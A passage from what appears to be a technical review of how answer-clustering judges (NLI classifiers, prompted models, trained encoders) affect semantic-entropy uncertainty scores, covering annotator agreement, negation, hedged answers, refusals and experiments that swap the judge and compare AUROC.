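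How well two people agree on groupings depends heavily on how clear the criterion is. *HUME* (2025) had pairs of annotators sort 30 texts into groups and measured their agreement with the adjusted Rand index, a form of pair agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index was 0.91 for texts about cities, 0.42 for Reddit discussions and −0.001 for scientific papers. Sorting by topic is a vaguer task than matching answers, so these numbers don't apply directly to answer clustering, but they are a good reason to measure agreement between annotators before treating one person's clusters as the truth.

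### Newer models as judges

Language models have improved much since GPT-3.5, and a current model may well make fewer mistakes on clear pairs, but recent human checks mostly concern related tasks. *Peerify* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims from peer reviews express the same proposition. An annotator who had not helped extract the claims judged 150 of these pairs without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 89.3% of them.

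That agreement rate is lower than the accuracy Kuhn and colleagues reported for a far weaker model, but the difference reflects the material more than the judges. Agreement ranged from 84% to 94% depending on which model had extracted the claims, and it was lowest for a model whose claims were often long or hard to understand out of context. Each percentage is based on 50 cases, so the highest and lowest differ by only five verdicts. As in the older checks, one person supplied the labels.

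*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has a better design for the labels but a smaller sample. Three annotators decided whether entailment held in each of 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems, and their majority vote was the reference for testing several language models as judges. Using three annotators allows a comparison between a judge's errors and the disagreement between people. But 55 pairs are too few to distinguish good judges from very good ones, since a judge that matched 50 of them could have a true accuracy from 80% to 96%.

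Strong models don't necessarily agree with one another, either. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a judge decides whether a model's report about itself matches its hidden behavior. Two other AI raters, Opus 5 and Sol, labelled a sample of the same cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge at a kappa of only 0.56 and 0.41, respectively. Matching a description to a behavior leaves more room for interpretation than matching two short answers, so this is weak evidence about clustering, but it suggests that a more capable judge won't remove disagreement where the standard for "the same" is loose.

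For semantic entropy, the most useful validation would draw pairs from the comparisons that the clustering loop makes and report false splits and false merges separately. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a judge had merged and found 8% clearly wrong. Checking only merged pairs takes less work, but it can't detect false splits.

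## Error analyses: negation, hedged answers, refusals and differences in detail

The table lists six kinds of answer pair that entailment judges have trouble with, since overall accuracy doesn't show which answers a judge gets wrong. In each case a model gives ten answers, five in each wording, so the discrete score is 0 if the judge treats the two wordings as equivalent and 0.693 if it puts them in separate clusters.

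| Kind of answer | Pair | A careful reader's verdict | Typical error | Correct score | Score after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The bridge opened in 1998" and "The bridge did not open in 1998" | Different | False merge | 0.693 | 0 |
| Double negation | "It is legal" and "It is not illegal" | Same | False split | 0 | 0.693 |
| Yes/no, asked whether the bridge opened | "No" and "It never opened" | Same | False split | 0 | 0.693 |
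| Hedge | "It is Paris" and "It may be Paris" | Same city, less confidence | Split | 0 if only the city matters | 0.693 |
| Refusal | "I don't know" and "I'm sorry, but I can't verify that date" | Neither gives an answer | Split | 0 | 0.693 |
| Detail | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Same, for someone who wants the year | Split | 0 | 0.693 |

Researchers have found problems with hedged answers, refusals and differences in detail in actual clustering pipelines. The evidence on negation comes almost entirely from general tests of NLI and related tasks. No published audit appears to count how often negation puts a sampled answer in the wrong cluster.

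### Negation

A classifier can learn from its training data to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. For each premise in MNLI, crowdworkers had to write a sentence that was definitely incorrect, and the quickest way to do that is to deny something in the premise. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are therefore especially common in contradictions, and a classifier that relies on them can get many labels right without working out what the sentence denies. Gururangan and colleagues documented such annotation artifacts in 2018, and *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka et al., 2026) cites their work in arguing that a correct label doesn't reveal how a model reached it. A judge that uses this shortcut may put "The bridge never opened" and "The bridge stayed closed" in separate clusters, even though they mean the same thing.

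The other shortcut is word overlap. Sentences that share nearly all their words usually agree, so a classifier can learn to label them as entailment and give too little weight to a single "not". The judge's input repeats the question before each answer, which makes this worse. After a ten-word question, "It did open" and "It did not open" differ by one word in fourteen.

Wu and Last's antonym test gives a rough measure of the second problem, since it also changes only one word. DeBERTa-large judged 19.4% of the altered MNLI sentences and their originals to entail each other, which would put them in the same cluster. The rate was 28.9% for RoBERTa-large and 13.9% for ModernBERT. Not all of these verdicts were mistakes. If the error rate of about 20% in Wu and Last's hand check also applied to these DeBERTa-large verdicts, the model would wrongly merge about 4% of the altered pairs.

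Older models handled "not" badly. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) cite Ettinger's 2020 finding that the language model BERT ignored negation when it filled in missing words. They also report earlier results on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. RoBERTa-large answered 54.1% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 13.6% of the groups of contrasting examples, because it often answered correctly for one version of a passage and incorrectly for another.

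A classifier's training data seem to matter more than its size. Tan and Blanco found that BERT and RoBERTa models exceed 99% accuracy on several parts of NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, two NLI benchmarks about negation, after fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own training examples. This is encouraging, but test examples that follow the same pattern as the training examples are easier than a model's free-form answers. Most judges in published semantic-entropy programs have had only general NLI training.

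Negation also takes many forms besides "not". Tan and Blanco list 214 expressions, including prefixes ("uncomfortable"), verbs ("forbid") and phrases ("no longer"). Most earlier attempts to improve models covered only "not", "n't" and "never". A prefix can reverse a sentence's meaning by adding two letters, as in "The treatment was ineffective". Tan and Blanco cite estimates that about 9% of sentences in Wikipedia contain negation, compared with more than a quarter in books and conversation. If short factual answers resemble Wikipedia, an audit of a few hundred pairs would contain few negations, and a judge could fail on most of them without losing much overall accuracy.

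### Negation and prompted models

Doan and colleagues tested small open-weight models on sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA". Each prompt gave an assumption and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. They wrote four prompts for each of 1,000 events, negating neither sentence, only the assumption, only the claim, or both. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect in all four conditions. Phi-4 Mini was less accurate when a sentence contained "not", and its accuracy was 90.5% when only the assumption was negated.

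They also changed the person, the action or the place, so that the assumption no longer settled whether the claim was true. Four of the seven models scored below 60% on these mismatched events, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on every test. This failure could matter more to clustering than the errors with "not", because visiting PlaceA and visiting PlaceB conflict in the same way as answering Paris and answering Rome. Under the strict rule, a model that wrongly answers "false" still keeps the two answers apart, but one that wrongly answers "true" in both directions merges them.

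In longer answers, a "not" may also belong to a side remark. When Doan and colleagues put three assumptions in each prompt, only one of them relevant, accuracy was 98.9% for Qwen3-8B and 89.4% for Phi-4 Mini. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant assumption left the verdict unchanged 98.9% and 92.1% of the time, respectively. Stronger models would probably do at least as well on such simple sentences, so a modern prompted judge is unlikely to make many errors because of a plain "not" in a short answer. This is an inference from a general test, because Doan and colleagues didn't cluster sampled answers.

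Their condition with two negations puts one in each sentence, which is easier than two in the same sentence. Wu and Last give an example of the harder kind, in which their program changed "It's not likely you'll forget that, right?" to "It's not improbable you'll forget that, right?" ModernBERT judged that the two sentences entail each other. This is a false merge, because the first suggests that you will remember and the second that you may well forget. A judge that reacts to the negation words would make the opposite mistake and wrongly separate "legal" from "not illegal".

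The form of negation also affects the accuracy of prompted models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asks models yes/no questions about what follows from statements of probability, and finds that accuracy differs greatly between negation with a prefix and the same negation with "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. That audit concerned ethical decisions rather than entailment, but it gives another reason to test double negation separately.

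### Yes/no questions

The meaning of a bare "no" depends on the question. It means the same as "It never opened" if the question was whether the bridge opened, and the opposite if the question was whether the bridge stayed closed. A judge that sees only the answers can't tell which meaning applies. Some questions make "no" ambiguous even to people. In reply to "Didn't the bridge open in 1998?", it could deny that the bridge opened then or reject the suggestion that it didn't.

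However, adding the question can also cause errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes a pipeline that wrapped every answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" before passing it to an MNLI classifier. The unfamiliar format lowered the entailment probabilities, and entropy rose even when the answers were almost identical. The fix was to turn the template off by default, which works for full sentences but leaves the classifier unable to interpret a bare "yes" or "no". A prompted judge is better for yes-or-no questions because its instructions can state the question separately.

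Mistakes also have a large effect on yes/no questions because there are only two substantive answers. If six of ten sampled answers are yes and four are no, the correct semantic entropy is 0.673 nats, and a single false merge between the two groups reduces it to zero. The biography experiment by Farquhar and colleagues can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they instructed GPT-4 to avoid yes/no questions.

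### Hedged answers

"It is Paris" entails "It may be Paris", but not the reverse. The strict rule therefore puts the two answers in different clusters even though they name the same city, while the relaxed rule puts them in the same one.

There is a reasonable case for separating hedged answers from unhedged ones, because a hedge changes what the speaker claims, and someone who hears "may" has more reason to check. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a 2025 paper on hedging, five people rated the confidence of each answer from 0 to 100. They gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" between 45 and 65, and an answer that began "I'm positive" between 85 and 95.

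The opposing view is that a hedge expresses confidence in an answer and isn't part of the answer. Consistent with this view, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract phrases such as "probably" and "highly likely" without any factual content, so that the same phrase would fit a sentence about any topic. A clustering program could remove those phrases and compare what remains.

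For semantic entropy, the second view is more convincing, because clustering measures variation in hedging rather than the amount of it:

| Ten answers | Score under the strict rule | Score with hedges removed |
|---|---|---|
| "It is Paris" ten times | 0 | 0 |
| "It is Paris" five times, "It may be Paris" five times | 0.693 | 0 |
| "It may be Paris" ten times | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule scores the model that hedges half the time as more uncertain than the one that always hedges, and it scores the one that always hedges the same as the one that never does. Removing the hedges at least makes the score consistent, because it then measures only whether the model names the same city each time. The confidence the hedges express needs a separate measurement, such as the average rating people would give the wording.

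Removing hedges can also reverse an answer's meaning. The examples in the extraction prompt include "unlikely" and "doubt that", and deleting "unlikely" from "It is unlikely to be Paris" turns a rejection of Paris into an endorsement. A program would have to treat such phrases as negations. It would also need a rule for "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance", which contains no answer without the hedge. Human raters scored that sentence between 25 and 45, but for clustering it is a refusal.

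GPT-4 tended to produce "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers", so Farquhar and colleagues asked it for as few words as possible. This probably reduced the hedging, but their results for short biography answers therefore provide little evidence about hedged ones.

### Refusals

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, ten times each. A large DeBERTa classifier grouped the answers. Claude 4.5 then checked whether the answers in each cluster were equivalent and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its annotations by hand.

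The audit found a clustering accuracy of 94%. Most errors were false splits between answers that conveyed the same lack of information, often verbose refusals or remarks such as "I am not sure, but...". The audit could detect false merges as well as false splits, so the prevalence of false splits is informative.

The 94% figure is harder to interpret because Lamb and colleagues don't say whether it counts questions, clusters or individual answers. If it counts questions, the classifier grouped all ten answers correctly for 94 of them, a much stronger result than 94% accuracy on pairs. Even then, the true rate could be from about 87% to 98%. The people checking the results also reviewed Claude's judgments instead of labelling the answers independently, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

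Lamb and colleagues also don't give the sampling temperature of the audited answers. They recommend tuning the temperature, and their best settings for this model and dataset ranged from 1.47 to 2.00. Kuhn and colleagues' judge did much worse on the jumbled answers they sampled at 1.5, so the audit may not apply to the higher settings.

In the audit, the classifier formed the clusters and Claude only checked them, so the result is not evidence about prompted judges. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) mistakenly describes the audit as a test of a pipeline with a language model as judge.

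The splits that the audit counts as errors may have helped to detect wrong answers. If a model refuses ten times and the judge treats all ten refusals as equivalent, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten identical confident answers. If the judge separates all ten, the entropy is 2.303, which correctly indicates that the model has no answer. Lamb and colleagues mark correctness mainly by comparing an answer's words with a reference, so a refusal would normally count as wrong, and giving it a high entropy would raise AUROC.

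A pipeline therefore needs an explicit rule for refusals. Suppose a model refuses six times in different words and answers "Paris" four times:

| Treatment of the refusals | Discrete score |
|---|---|
| Discard them before clustering | 0 |
| Put them all in one cluster | 0.67 |
| Give each its own cluster | 1.75 |
| Set the score to its maximum because they are the majority | 2.30 |

Matta and colleagues discard refusals and answers that run out of space. They measure confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agree, so this model would get a confidence of 100% in Paris. It would get 100% even if it refused in 15 of 16 samples and answered in only one. This measure may be appropriate for testing how consistent a model is when it answers, but it hides that the model usually refuses.

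GPT-4 often refused to answer in Farquhar and colleagues' biography experiment, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". They had not often seen refusals from LLaMA 2, Falcon or Mistral, the models in their main experiments.

When all three new answers to a question are refusals that share a cluster and the original claim is in a cluster of its own, the rule raises the ordinary discrete score from 0.562 to 1.386. It also removes the judge's influence, because the score is the same whether the judge merges or separates the refusals.

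But a list of phrases is a crude way to recognize refusals. "I can't say" contains none of the four phrases, so a set of such refusals would be clustered like ordinary answers. "The cause of death is unknown" contains one of them but may be a correct answer, and if the model gives it consistently, the rule changes a low score to the highest possible one. A prompted model could separate refusals from answers before clustering, but its judgments would also need checking.

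### Differences in detail

In the BSkyB case, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave 1 October 1998 as its main answer. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the further samples, two with the full date and one with only the year. Grouped that way, those three alone have an entropy of 0.637. Unlike semantic entropy, the entropy over wordings correctly did not flag the answer.

Added details can distort the clustering more than missing ones. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented history, statistics or a wrong region. The judge separated them, and the normalized entropy reached its maximum of 1. The pipeline now extracts a short answer from each response before clustering. This is right if the score is meant to measure uncertainty about the capital, but it discards the inconsistency between the details, which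 was a useful sign that they were made up.

How much a difference in detail should matter when grouping answers depends on the purpose. In a medical experiment, *Calibrated?* (2026) has GPT-5-mini group all the answers to a question at once, using a prompt that lists differences that matter, such as different diagnoses or drugs. The paper argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair for one experiment with fixed instructions, but scores from two experiments are not comparable if one separates answers that differ in dosage and the other groups them together.

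The method in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) keeps a vague answer and a specific one in separate clusters but records that the specific one entails the vague one. In the paper's example, a model names the monarch for whose coronation William Walton wrote a march. "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", so the method divides the probability of the vaguer answer equally between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. It also estimates the probability of answers that the sample missed and spreads it over all the possible meanings.

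If the three BSkyB samples had equal probability, the one-way relation alone would lower the entropy from 0.637 to 0.451. The relaxed rule would lower it to zero. A score of 0.451 makes sense if "1998" means that the model doesn't know the day, but it is too high if the model simply left the day out.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and ten models, with five short answers per question, and it beat ordinary semantic entropy significantly more often than not. The gains were modest. With Llama-2-7b, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.776 to 0.773 on SQuAD. The one-way relations may explain little of the improvement, because the method also changes how unseen answers affect the score. In two of their examples, all the samples share one cluster, so there are no relations to record, yet the score still rises from 0 to 0.28 in one and to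 0.47 in the other.

The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. It is also unsuitable for long answers, because each one has such a small probability that nearly all the probability would go to answers the sample missed.

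## Experiments that exchange the judge: effects on scores and method rankings

Scoring the same answers again with a different judge directly tests how much a judge's errors matter. A clean experiment would change only the judge and keep the sampled answers, their order, the correctness labels and the entropy formula fixed. It would then report how much each question's entropy and the AUROC changed, and whether the ranking of uncertainty measures changed.

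Experiments that compare judges have to give each judge the same sampled answers, because otherwise the judge's effect can't be separated from changes caused by resampling. *Anchor and Check* drew two separate sets of five answers per question and, for both sets, accepted an answer only if all five samples agreed. The decision differed between the two sets for 9.9% of 9,600 combinations of model and question.

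Scoring the same questions with both judges also makes the comparison more precise. An unlucky sample of questions lowers both AUROCs, so the difference between them is usually less uncertain than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but the judges may still differ when the intervals overlap.

Four experiments come close to this design. *Anchor and Check* and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* change little except how answers are compared. Gautam and colleagues compared an NLI classifier with embeddings, as did Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, but both groups also changed other parts of the procedure.

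| Experiment | Original comparison | Replacement | What else changed | Change in AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anchor and Check* | Exact match | Exact match or two-way entailment | Nothing | −0.015 to −0.016 |
| *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* | Two-way entailment | Encoder trained to match answers | The standard of sameness | +0.116 on average |
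| Gautam and colleagues | Two-way entailment | Embeddings | Threshold tuned for AUROC | −0.143 to +0.121 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Two-way entailment | Embeddings | Clustering algorithm, text cleaning, tuning for AUROC | −0.014 to +0.023 |

These figures describe error detection, not the entropy itself, and the two can behave very differently.

### Why entropy can double while AUROC stays the same

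Suppose a model answers four questions ten times each, and two judges, one lenient and one strict, cluster the same forty answers. Only the lenient judge ignores small differences in detail.

| Main answer | Clusters, lenient judge | Score | Clusters, strict judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| Right | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 |
| Wrong | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.22 |
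| Wrong | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 |

Replacing the lenient judge with the strict one raises the mean score from 0.49 to 1.12, but both wrong answers still score above both right ones, so AUROC is 1 with either judge. A program that raises an alarm above 0.5 flags only the wrong answers with the lenient judge, but flags every answer with the strict one. Separating right from wrong answers with the strict judge requires a threshold between 0.94 and 1.22, and any threshold in that range would miss at least one wrong answer with the lenient judge.

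*Anchor and Check* reports a real example of the same problem, but with a change in the number of samples rather than the judge. Accepting an answer only when all samples agree amounts to an entropy threshold of zero. With five samples, this rule accepted 72.5% of answers, and 7.9% of those were wrong. With ten samples, it accepted 67.6%, and 6.3% of those were wrong. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.824 and 0.829. When the paper set each threshold so that 84% of answers passed, the error rates were also nearly equal, at 12.3% and 12.0%.

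Someone who changes the judge should therefore keep the share of flagged questions the same and adjust the threshold to match. This requires only a batch of unlabelled questions scored with the new judge. The error rate among the accepted answers may still change, and checking it requires labels.

Calibration error, as researchers often compute it, won't reveal the problem either. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, for example, converts each method's scores into confidences with a function fitted separately on held-out data. If a judge doubled every score, the fitted function would change to compensate, and the calibration error would look the same.

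### Choosing a judge by how well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge for sentences and DeBERTa for biographies, and they report the ablation behind this choice in their supplement. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* summarizes the earlier result as only limited gains from switching between ready-made comparison methods, and argues that the gains were small because none of those methods suits the task. Comparing the main sentence and biography experiments can't isolate the judge's effect, because the answering models, answer lengths and matching rules also differ.

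Choosing DeBERTa for its AUROC on training data also required labels, because AUROC is calculated from answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe semantic entropy as unsupervised because it needs no labelled examples of confabulations, but this description applies only to computing the score. In a new field without marked answers, researchers can't repeat the selection, and the judge that did best on biographies may not do best there.

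Choosing a judge by AUROC can also favor a less accurate one, because wrongly splitting paraphrases into separate clusters raises the uncertainty score of a consistently wrong answer. Suppose a judge recognizes paraphrases better on familiar topics, where the answering model is also more often right. The judge will then fail more often on questions the model gets wrong, and it may achieve a higher AUROC than a judge that groups every answer correctly. The resulting score may well detect wrong answers better, but it no longer measures how widely the model's answers differ in meaning.

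Small samples also make the selection unreliable. The biography dataset has 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, so the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 extends about 0.09 in each direction. A paired comparison of two judges would be more precise, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 would still be weak evidence that one judge is better.

### Adding entailment to exact matching

*Anchor and Check* mainly studies a different way of detecting errors and compares it with semantic entropy. Eight open-weight models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. On two of these, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the original rule treats short answers as the same only if they are identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. The replacement also treats two answers as the same if a small DeBERTa classifier predicts that each entails the other, given the question, so it can only add matches.

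On these two datasets, AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method that relies on agreement between answers. The paper's own method, the three-call check in the table, compares a model's main answer with its answer to a reworded prompt and with another model's answer. Pooled entropy is semantic entropy over samples from two models.

| Method | Exact match | With entailment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
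| Three-call check | 0.837 | 0.820 | −0.017 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.824 | 0.808 | −0.016 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.822 | 0.807 | −0.015 |
| Pooled entropy, 3 samples | 0.845 | 0.824 | −0.021 |
| Pooled entropy, 5 samples | 0.838 | 0.815 | −0.023 |
| Pooled entropy, 10 samples | 0.828 | 0.802 | −0.026 |

Three pairs of methods switched order. Pooled entropy with five samples went from 0.001 ahead of the three-call check to 0.005 behind it. Pooled entropy with ten samples went from slightly ahead of single-model entropy with either five or ten samples to slightly behind both. The paper gives no intervals for these figures, but its intervals for similar comparisons on all six datasets extend nearly 0.01 in each direction, so reversals this small are not evidence of a real change in ranking.

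The paper reports that, averaged over all six datasets, no comparison between methods moved by more than 0.004. Four of those datasets have numbers or option letters as answers, for which the rule stayed the same, so the averaging shrinks any effect on the other two to a third of its size.

The classifier merged 9,812 of the 297,463 pairs of answers. A single rater audited 200 merges and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the clearly wrong merges joined different short names from TriviaQA, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". Given the sample size, the share of clearly wrong merges could be from 5% to 13%.

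Oddly, detection got worse even though most of the merges were right. A few wrong merges may hurt detection a lot, since a single one can erase an even split between two answers. Another possibility is that models vary their wording more when they are wrong, so even a correct merge removes a useful signal. Liang and colleagues found that signal to be weak, which favors the first explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. According to the paper, a larger classifier should avoid most of the wrong merges, and the conclusion applies only to the small model tested.

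On three of the eight models, semantic entropy detected errors no better with ten samples than with five. Over-fragmentation was a likely cause, because exact matching splits paraphrases and more samples bring more paraphrases. But the pattern remained after the classifier replaced exact matching and merged the paraphrases, so the paper ruled that explanation out.

### Keeping the formulas and replacing the comparison

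*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* finds a much larger effect. It splits each uncertainty measure into a comparison, which produces one number for every pair of answers, and a formula, which turns those numbers into a score. It keeps each published formula and replaces the comparison. Three text models and three image models each answered questions from three datasets, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave 20 sampled answers per question.

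For semantic entropy, the original judge is a DeBERTa classifier trained on MNLI. The replacement is an encoder that turns the question and one answer into a vector. Two answers share a cluster if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.5. The encoder processes each answer once instead of every pair of answers, which cuts the comparison time from more than one second per question to about 0.03 seconds.

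| Measure | AUROC, original comparison | AUROC, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat version | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, Matérn version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of embedding similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy, which compares no answers | 0.640 | 0.640 |

The paper reports 120 improvements in 126 comparisons. Eighteen of these involve a version of token entropy that uses the encoder to weight individual tokens, not to judge whether answers mean the same thing. Of the other 108, 105 were improvements. Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and in 13 of them the separate 95% intervals don't overlap.

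Here the ranking of methods really does change. Token entropy averages the model's uncertainty about each next token in a single answer, so it needs no judge and makes a good fixed point. With DeBERTa as the judge, it beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 18 combinations. With the encoder, semantic entropy overtook it in eight of those ten. In three of the eight, the intervals are clearly apart both before and after the exchange:

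| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, TriviaQA | 0.458 ± 0.038 | 0.659 ± 0.034 | 0.843 ± 0.026 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, WebQuestions | 0.436 ± 0.025 | 0.615 ± 0.023 | 0.733 ± 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebQuestions | 0.557 ± 0.025 | 0.641 ± 0.024 | 0.736 ± 0.022 |

A researcher who tested only the first version would conclude that sampling 20 answers and grouping them by meaning is worse than using the token probabilities of one answer. Token entropy stayed ahead in two combinations, both on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts.

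Replacing the NLI classifier with the encoder also narrows the gap between formulas. The heat version of Kernel Language Entropy leads semantic entropy by 0.067 with the classifier and by 0.030 with the encoder, so more than half of its apparent advantage depends on the judge. One likely reason is that Kernel Language Entropy uses graded entailment scores, which lose less information than yes-or-no verdicts when the classifier is unsure.

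### What the trained encoder changes

The DeBERTa baseline in this experiment is unusually weak, with an AUROC below 0.5, which means that right answers tended to get higher entropy than wrong ones. The prompts did not limit answer length, so one sample might be a bare name and the next a sentence with extra facts. The paper paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. DeBERTa gave these pairs a mean entailment probability of 0.29, while the encoder gave them a mean similarity of 0.80.

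Not all of these low scores are mistakes. In the printed example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that Darwin published the book in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so even a perfect judge would separate the two under the strict rule. The encoder instead tests whether both texts give the same answer to the question. The gain in AUROC therefore comes from both a better judge and a standard that suits the task better, and the experiment doesn't measure the two effects separately.

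A harder problem is that the encoder could have learned to group right answers and scatter wrong ones, which would raise AUROC without measuring meaning any better. The training examples were Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,720 usable questions from NQ-Open, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong. Training pulled pairs of right answers together and pushed right and wrong answers apart, but it never included two wrong answers that mean the same thing.

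The paper responds that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input. As an example, it reports a similarity of 0.980 between two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 between two naming Paris. One easy pair of wrong answers is weak evidence. Measuring the rate of false splits on a set of wrong answers that people had grouped by meaning would address the objection directly.

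Further tests in the same paper avoid some of these difficulties because they keep the encoder's architecture and change only what it learned. They use the entropy of embedding similarities as the formula:

| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matching pairs only | 0.650 |
| No additional training | 0.679 |
| Matching pairs, and answers to other questions as mismatches | 0.705 |
| Matching pairs, and wrong answers to the same question as mismatches | 0.759 |

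With the last kind of training, six starting encoders scored within 0.009 of one another. The distinctions an encoder had learned to make mattered far more than the choice of starting encoder.

The strictness of the judge matters nearly as much as the choice of judge. Raising the similarity needed for a match from 0.3 to 0.7 lifted the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, a gain of 0.095, compared with 0.112 from replacing DeBERTa at the standard setting of 0.5. The paper kept 0.5 to avoid tuning on its test data. On pairs of answers that differ in one key fact, the encoder's mean similarity was 0.45, so at 0.5 it probably still merges many contradictory answers, which would explain why a stricter setting helps.

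### Entailment against embeddings

The choice of comparison seems to matter much less when answers are short. Raveendran and colleagues asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as briefly as possible on five datasets. Semantic entropy with DeBERTa had AUROCs of 0.767 to 0.791 on TriviaQA, compared with an average of 0.577 in the experiment with unrestricted answers. The two experiments also used different answering models, but answers of a few words contain less extra detail that could lead a judge to treat them as different.

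They replaced DeBERTa with embeddings and the greedy loop with K-medoids, which groups answers around typical members. AUROC rose in 16 of 20 settings, and the average change over all 20 was +0.005. The reported standard deviations are 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the individual differences could be noise. Three of the four declines were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, possibly because embeddings distinguish numbers poorly. Semantic entropy and the entropy over whole answers, which needs no judge, switched ranks in only one setting, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on SVAMP, where semantic entropy went from 0.006 ahead to 0.008 behind.

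The two versions differ in more than how they compare answers. Raveendran and colleagues cleaned the text before embedding it and used AUROC to choose two clustering settings for each model and dataset. Their formula also sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while Farquhar and colleagues average them. Any of these differences could account for a gain of 0.005.

Their procedure puts all the answers in one cluster only if the embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it looks for the best division into two or more clusters. Ten answers that all mean Paris but use two wordings will therefore always be wrongly split into at least two clusters. This did not make detection worse, at least with short answers that often repeat word for word, so a grouping rule can reach a competitive AUROC even if it splits answers that all mean the same thing.

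Gautam and colleagues found larger differences in both directions. They tested 48 combinations of three models that answer questions about medical images, two datasets, four answer styles, and whether the question was attached to each answer. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC with the NLI classifier in 35 combinations and with embeddings in 13. The embedding method used a similarity threshold chosen to maximize AUROC, while the NLI classifier was not tuned, so the comparison if anything understates the NLI classifier's lead.

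The style of answer affected which method did better. NLI was ahead in all 12 combinations when the prompt asked for a single sentence, but embeddings were ahead in 7 of 12 when it asked for the shortest possible label. NLI's lead on sentences is consistent with DeBERTa's poor results on unrestricted answers, because the prompt fixed the sentences' form and the classifier seldom had to compare a bare name with a long explanation.

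Attaching the question could change the winner as well. For Qwen2.5-VL giving minimal labels on the radiology dataset, semantic entropy had these AUROCs:

| Input to the comparison | NLI classifier | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.772 | 0.651 |
| Answer only | 0.764 | 0.778 |

Repeating the question hardly affected the classifier but made the embeddings much worse, probably because two short labels get similar embeddings when each follows the same long question. Training can remove this weakness. The encoder in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* did better with the question than without it, by 0.017 on average.

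Gautam and colleagues also computed a second measure, VASE, which compares the clusters for clean and distorted versions of an image. Replacing the classifier with embeddings reversed the ranking of semantic entropy and VASE in 11 of the 48 combinations. In the largest reversal, semantic entropy went from 0.022 ahead of VASE to 0.015 behind it. The researchers give no intervals and treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise. None of the 11 reversals is convincing by that standard, because none has a gap above 0.02 with both judges.

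### When the grader shares the judge's mistakes

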